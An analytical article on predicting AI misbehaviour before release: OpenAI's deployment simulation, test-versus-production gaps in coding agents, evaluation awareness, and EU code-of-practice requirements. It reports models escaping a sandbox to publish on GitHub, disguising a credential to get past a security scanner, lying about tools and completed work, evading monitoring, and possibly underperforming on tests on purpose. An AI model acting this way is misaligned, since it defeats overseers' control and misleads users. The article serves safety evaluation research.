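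## Forecasting ChatGPT misbehaviour from earlier conversations

An operator can check a new model on its own tasks only after the developer releases it. The developer has the model sooner, and if it runs a popular product, it also has a record of what people asked the previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that uses such a record in place of test prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

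### How the method works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details. They delete everything after each chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. An automated grader with fixed instructions then checks every reply for each failure on the list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 to check the forecast.

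If r(5.4 → 5.2) is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people began with GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) is its failure rate in actual use, the method assumes that

r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4 → 5.2).

The sample already has the product's mix of inputs, so nobody has to sort them into types and reweight them. The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses anything that develops as a user reacts to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

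The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It used each model's conversations to forecast the next model's failures, giving three forecasts for each of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven of these kinds concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonest behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

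Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the researchers already had the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when they simulated those releases. They publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The study's main results use the April forecasts. The researchers could not have fitted these to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

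### Which failures became more common

OpenAI usually compares models on challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of failure. For each release, Williams and colleagues checked whether the two methods had correctly predicted which failures would become more common and which less.

| Change in the actual rate | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
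|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than small ones. Its one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, which it predicted would become less common but which rose by two thirds. On small changes it did little better than chance, but several of those rates hardly moved, so there was almost nothing to predict. Across all 20 kinds of failure, it got 84 percent of the large changes right.

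The gap between 12 and 7 is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. All the models passed every extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. But the actual rates were tiny. A rate of 2 per 100,000 is about four cases in a sample of 200,000 conversations, and a fall from four to two could easily be chance. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the ten large changes and the challenging prompts on seven.

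A forum post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the simulation's 92 percent result to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 large changes come from that release. The simulation got all four right, while the challenging prompts got two right. This is encouraging, but four blind predictions are too few to establish a success rate.

### The forecast of no change

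Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over the 60 combinations of failure and release. This figure overstates how good the forecasts were, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

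The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column also serves as the forecast that assumes no change.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
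| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, where a model misstates or invents what a tool returned. The rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5 percent of it. The simulation was least accurate for calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a decline, when the rate actually tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

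They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). The score for each failure was the negative log-likelihood,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures among N replies. A lower score is better. This rule gives common failures much more weight. Being wrong by a factor of 2.5 about fabricated facts cost the simulation more than being wrong by a factor of 21 about calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, and without lying about tools it would have done much worse. Fabricated facts may also be hard to measure, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns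 that the software that removes identifying details may cause false positives in that category. The test therefore doesn't show that the simulation is useless, but it gives no reason to think it generally predicts rates better than last year's figures would.

The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on failures whose rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which failures those will be. A developer needs to know how reliable a forecast of a large change is. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a change from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of 1.5 or more for eight failures. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way.

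The simulation did better in the comparison with challenging prompts. To turn scores on those prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of failure to the results of three earlier models. The simulation came closer to the actual rate for six of nine kinds of failure (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the fitted rates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. A line fitted to three points is also a weak baseline. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 11.4. The forecasts registered before release were not clearly more accurate than either alternative.

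### Changed conversations or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The error then splits into two factors:

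r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

In the first bracketed factor, the model and the simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulation. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The unfaithful copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changed conversations can explain at most that much of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. That leaves a factor of at least 8 for the copy. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search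 gives different results a month later and a model may misbehave precisely because a tool failed. A failure that consists of misusing the browser may well be especially hard to reproduce.

Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict, so for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. This second model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the second model lacked these aids.

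Part of the copying error was a consistent bias, which a developer can try to remove. The simulation underestimated harassment by both GPT-5.4 (36.5 instead of 63.4) and GPT-5.2 (37.6 instead of 56.0). Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate by the simulated change gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual 63.4. But over the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this correction improves four forecasts and makes about as many worse.

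OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) now reports changes in this way, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It predicts that sexual content will rise by 40 percent and that bad responses about mental health will fall by roughly 40 percent, with no other significant changes. The test used a 10 percent significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one unchanged category in ten would show a significant change by chance. The simulation has also become more accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations.

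OpenAI's improvements changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. In April, it estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce about 56 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. In July, it estimated 8.6 for Sol, although it had found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of that gap presumably comes from changes in measurement. Anyone who compared the two system cards without knowing about these changes would conclude that harassment had fallen by 85 percent.

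It is less clear how to deal with changes in the conversations. For most failures, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. This won't help if a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because people won't have used the new ability in any earlier conversation. The releases in the study were only months apart and were all used in the same product, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

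### Whether a model could tell

Anti-scheming tests may give misleadingly low rates of misbehaviour if models recognise them as tests. To see whether simulated conversations have this problem, the researchers gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for metagaming, meaning any thought about how people oversee or score it, and for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test.

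| | Judged to be a test | Metagaming | Stated awareness of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on a task's scoring | 100% | 76.03% | 1.20% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29% | 0% |

The detector flagged almost every ordinary test as a test, largely because of its format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. It flagged real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often. Many of the real conversations it flagged were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

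The scheming tests differ widely, which their averages don't show. One test, in which a model can sabotage safety work, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and nearly all of the model's statements that it was being tested. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never said this, yet the detector identified 99.7 to 100 percent of those tests' samples as tests. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore poor evidence that a test looks real.

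These results remove one reason for a model to behave differently in the simulation, at least for GPT-5.2. Some models might still be able to tell the difference, since the detector never compared real and simulated versions of the same chat side by side. A forecast can also be wrong even if the model doesn't recognise the simulation. The model mentioned being tested less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. A commenter on the forum post suggests this is because failing tools and other surprises, which make models suspicious, occur more often in real use.

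### A public substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would do better, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

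The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, gives slightly different figures because it covers five models, including the older o3, while the paper's WildChat analysis covers three. For each kind of failure, the post ranks the five models by their actual rates and by their WildChat rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, close to the 0.6 that results from swapping the first and third models in an otherwise correct ranking. The public data are therefore informative about which models fail more often, but rankings based on them often misplace one or two models.

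WildChat was worst at predicting six kinds of failure that are most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. That number is hard to interpret because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight failures that includes all six. The two figures can't be averages of the same kind. It is still plausible that WildChat does worse on these six, and their other scoring rule also shows this. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. Their "actual" rates for these six failures also come from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the study doesn't test whether WildChat can predict how agents behave.

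Outsiders also can't read the reasoning of most commercial models. When the grader had only the replies and tool calls, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer often looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

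Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They gave the models 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

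The close agreement between results from everyday prompts and from deliberate provocation is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary behaviour may reveal how a model will act when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. The second explanation seems to fit the earlier evidence better, in which three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same models differently. If newer models generally do better on both measures, release dates alone would also explain much of the agreement. Neither ranking measures how often a model will deceive anyone in a particular product.

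### Beyond ordinary ChatGPT use

The Deployment Simulation forecasts cover only part of how people use OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. It also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Users who gave permission may differ from those who didn't, much as Opower's first utilities differed from later ones.

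The rates are also averages over everything people discuss, so, as with Anthropic's refusal rates, the rate on one subject can be much higher. GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 replies. If one reply in 1,000 concerned self-harm, 3.7 percent of those replies would be unsafe.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits the method to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten cases daily. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests. The audit for unknown failures has itself had little testing. The researchers say it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that failure was common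 and they already knew about it when they checked.

OpenAI built the models, chose the failures, ran the simulation and supplied the grader, a version of GPT-5. If the grader missed half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both were half the true rate. To detect dishonest conduct, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may reveal less in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Having people check a random sample of replies, including ones the grader passed, would help find failures the grader missed, but would only partly help with dishonesty that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

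A company that builds on OpenAI's models can apply the method to its own records, if its users have agreed to this. Before switching to a new model, it can have that model answer a sample of past conversations, which tests the model on the company's own users and instructions. A small sample will reveal only common failures. If one reply in 1,000 fails, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about ten failures, and the 95% interval for the true rate will run from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. At the rate GPT-5.4 showed for calculator hacking, the same sample would contain three or four cases.

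## Coding agents in safety tests and in real work

Past conversations mostly show how a model handles ordinary requests. To find out what an agent does at a risky moment, such as when it meets a warning halfway through a job, developers usually write a task that includes such a moment. On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, in which Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared one test of this kind with real work in Codex. They found that all six models they studied did worse in the test than in real work.

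### Matching the test with real decisions

In the test, an agent must decide how to respond to a warning it finds during a long task. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might find a note that another team still needs one of the folders. It would pass by leaving that folder alone or asking first. Hsu and Arnesen compared success rates in the test with those on production decisions that depend on a comparable distinction, taken from de-identified Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), success was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in production, depending on the model.

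OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a summary published a month later, calls the result somewhat surprising because one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. o3 had done so in the anti-scheming experiment.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the warnings rather than from how models respond to tests. Hsu and Arnesen describe the matching as approximate, and the warnings in a test may be harder to interpret than those in ordinary work. Suppose a model respects 90 percent of plain warnings and 40 percent of ambiguous ones, in tests and real work alike. If four in five warnings are plain in real work but only one in five in the test, the model will respect 80 percent of warnings in real work and 50 percent in the test, a gap of 30 points without any change in behaviour. All six models had a gap in the same direction, but that doesn't rule out this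 explanation, because they all took the same test.

### What the models thought the test was for

Hsu and Arnesen propose another explanation. The models often recognised the test. They mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test attempts, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real work. But in some attempts they mistook it for a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page in the hope that an agent will obey them. An agent should ignore such instructions. A genuine warning can look similar, because it can also appear in text the agent finds while working and conflict with the user's request, so a model that suspects an injection has a reason to ignore the warning.

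Infobae gives the success rates:

| Aim the model inferred | Success |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting injected instructions (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

OpenAI had described a similar mistake in its March post on metagaming. A model may correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that it must follow every instruction to pass.

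As a rough estimate, if every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall success rate would have been 15.2 points higher, enough to close the smallest gap but less than half of the largest, which was 37.4 points. Attempts with a wrong guess succeeded 38.5 points less often, so a model would have to guess wrong in about 97 percent of its attempts to produce the largest gap, unless wrong guesses lowered its success rate more than they did for other models. Hsu and Arnesen report that the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong aim, but 97 percent is hard to believe. Harder test cases may account for some of the rest.

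The difference between 61.3 and 22.8 percent may also exaggerate the effect of the guess. If the figures pool all six models, and models that often ignore warnings also tend to guess wrong, part of the difference comes from differences between the models, not from the guess. Apollo Research withdrew a similar interpretation for GPT-5 after tracing the pattern to differences between environments. A model might also decide to ignore a warning first and call it an injection afterwards. Researchers can sort attempts only by what the model writes down, which may be very little. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) it covers.

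### Telling the model what the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen gave the agents information about the test to see whether guessing about it changes their behaviour. Telling the agents only that this was an evaluation did not significantly change their success. Telling them the right aim changed it substantially, and telling them a wrong aim changed it substantially in the opposite direction.

The first result doesn't prove that awareness is harmless. The models already mentioned a test in most attempts, so the extra sentence gave them little new information. It also didn't state the test's aim. If it led the models to guess the aim correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, the effects could have cancelled out.

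The second result is good evidence that models act on an aim that someone gives them. But telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, and the same sentence might well improve its behaviour in real work too. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from guesses the models made on their own. A more direct test would be to edit the guess in a model's reasoning, as researchers did with o3's mentions of a test.

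If the effect of evaluation awareness depends on the test's aim, awareness should raise scores on some tests and lower them on others. *WARP* reports on six models in tests where an agent reads web pages containing injected instructions. In one of these tests, DoomArena, adding a statement that the task was an evaluation cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 points, while an unrelated statement of the same length did not reduce it. Suspecting an injection test helps a model in DoomArena, where the suspicion is correct, but hurts it in OpenAI's warnings test, where the suspicion is wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar split in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when its reasoning treated requests as a test of its ability than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries.

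Expecting a grade was enough to make at least one model behave badly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. An obvious test would therefore have overstated how badly the model behaved in ordinary conversation, but a perfectly disguised test would have missed the problem.

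### Comparing models by their test scores

Models that scored better in the warnings test still tended to do better in real work, and OpenAI concludes that the test is still useful for comparing models. Results from six models are only modest evidence of this, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge. Two unrelated rankings of six models will have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 about one time in eight.

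The gaps also differ enough to reverse the ranking of two models. If a model with the smallest gap scored 60 percent in the test and a model with the largest gap scored 40 percent, their success rates in real work would be 70.2 and 77.4 percent. For the same reason, a developer can't reliably forecast a new model's behaviour by adding the average gap to its test score.

### A long-running model that passed the existing tests

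Four months before this study, OpenAI reported a case in which its tests had made a model look safer than it was. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

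In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

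In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the software that scored its answers. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner, and wrote both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so.

Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met such barriers, so tests designed for them had little reason to run for hours. A half-hour test would have recorded no escape in the GitHub case. A test that scored each action separately might also have missed the problem, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. But both incidents happened during scored tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how often the model would do such things in unscored work.

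### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, on the principle that test tasks should resemble real ones in kind and length. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, gave users a better view of what it was doing, and added a monitor that reads whole sessions and can pause them. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in production. Any safety test needs this link between test results and behaviour in real use, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. Because the company introduced several safeguards before restoring access, outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed.

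To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. The low rating is reasonable for the outcome but less so for the attempt. In the first several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

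Replays can also make a change look more effective than it was, because a model does not do the same thing every time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of runs in each of many situations. A developer who repeats only the runs that went wrong will see misbehaviour fall from 100 to 30 percent without having changed anything. A fair test compares the changed model with the old model rerun in the same situations.

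In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the decision to pause the model but argues that repeatedly patching the latest problem may leave the underlying one in place. OpenAI raised a related concern in March that developers who turn each failure they catch into a test, then improve models against it, may end up selecting models that misbehave only where nobody is watching. Reserving some incidents for testing only would help show whether a model has learned more than its training cases, though it would not reveal failures that nobody has caught.

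### Too harsh and too lenient at once

A test can overstate how often a model fails in the situations it includes and provide no evidence about any others. In the example below, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions. The 54 percent is the overall failure rate in the warnings test, and the other figures are invented.

| Situation | Sessions | Failure rate in test | Predicted failures | Failure rate in use | Actual failures |
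|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent meets a warning | 500 | 54% | 270 | 30% | 150 |
| Barrier holds up the agent for an hour or more | 50 | Not tested | 0 | 20% | 10 |

The test predicts 270 failures and only 160 occur, but it misses all ten sandbox escapes. If one escape does more damage than 12 ignored warnings, the test understates the total damage even though it overstates the number of failures.

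A developer can't fix this by demanding a higher score on the existing test. Training a model until it passes a warnings test that is too harsh might produce an agent that stops at every harmless notice, or one that has only learned what the test is for, and neither result would prevent the ten escapes.

A model that does worse on a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, than it does in real use looks safer than it is. This error is more worrying than the opposite one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report, including that a model might deliberately do badly to improve its chances of release.

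Records of real work can help correct both kinds of error. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent of sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2 percent included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own use, so rates at other companies may differ.

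Such records have gaps too. OpenAI notes that monitors miss some misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, it also hides what the model would have done without it. For rare or very harmful failures, the company uses auditor agents, which repeatedly change a task to find ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because the auditors look for failures, their results show which failures can happen but not how often they do.

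The gap between test and use may also change with each new model. OpenAI has started tracking it and says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

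## What safety claims and the EU code of practice require

Developers publish test results to support the claim that a model is safe enough to release, and European Union regulators can now demand the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from the models' capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, offers providers one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

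### External validity in the code

Signatories promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary requires evaluations to be "suitably calibrated" so that their results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The word "calibrated" suggests that the provider should know how a rate in the test relates to the rate in use. But the glossary also allows a provider to show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, its diversity, and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". A provider that documented these carefully but measured nothing could argue that it had complied. Such a description of OpenAI's warnings test might have listed every difference from real work without revealing that models did worse in the test.

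Other provisions come closer to requiring a check against actual use. Providers must test a model with the kind of software and tools it is expected to be used with, and must monitor it after release. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". They can know that accuracy only if they have compared earlier forecasts with what happened, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

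Before release, the provider sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if people start using the model in materially different ways, or if developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, with some exceptions.

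### Relying on a similar model

If a provider judges a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, it doesn't need independent outsiders to evaluate the model for that risk, either before or after release. If the judgement covers every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates. The provider still has to make its own assessment.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full assessment. The provider must know its characteristics well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if the provider

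- foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise,
- finds that its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all "lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, and
- knows of no difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

(Lower scores count as safer presumably because these benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking.)

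This is sensible for a smaller version of an existing model that people will use in the same way. It works badly when two models differ in something the benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI's long-running model caused problems that the existing tests had missed, and it might well have looked similar to its predecessors on short benchmarks. The last condition should still have excluded it, because OpenAI knew it had built the model to work alone for much longer. The protection depends mostly on how honestly a provider applies that condition. Low scores can also be misleading if a model does badly on purpose, which is why the code separately requires providers to minimise the risk of deception during tests.

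Small differences can also add up. The code lets providers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't clearly stop them from using each new model as the reference for the next. If ten models in a row each scored 2 percent higher than the one before, the last would score about 22 percent higher than the original. Comparing every new model with the original would avoid this.

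### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

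The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

In late August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, the article adds. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according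 to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. This is a particular problem for external validity, because the provider holds most of the production records that could show whether its tests predicted how its models behave in use.

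### How much data a claim needs

The code doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes three conditions for any claim that goes beyond the items in a test. The test must have enough items, its inputs must represent actual use, and the model must still pass when people reword the items or try new kinds of attack.

The required number of items depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a model's failure rate on some type of request is either p or half of p. If it answers n independent prompts without a failure, then

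odds of the higher rate afterwards = odds before × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 percent, a clean result on all of them cuts the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. If p is 0.1 percent, the same result cuts those odds by only 23 percent, which is hardly any evidence.

| Actual failure rate (p) | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
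|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Kaur also argues, correctly, that above a certain failure rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is easy to misread, because both results can favour the safer model. A model with a failure rate of 1 percent should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests that the true rate is lower than 1 percent.

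Many benchmarks also contain less information than their size suggests, because their makers write families of prompts in which each prompt differs from the others only in wording. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones (520/[1 + 24 × 0.1]).

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than showing that a model rarely fails. Kaur calculated the chance that each of eight test suites would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance ranged from 15 percent for a suite of 250 prompts to 59 percent for one of 2,100, and reaching 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur treated the two models' results as independent, so a developer who gives both models the same prompts may need fewer. The suites also measure different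 things (one tests whether models refuse harmless requests), so the figures describe sample sizes and don't rank the suites by quality.

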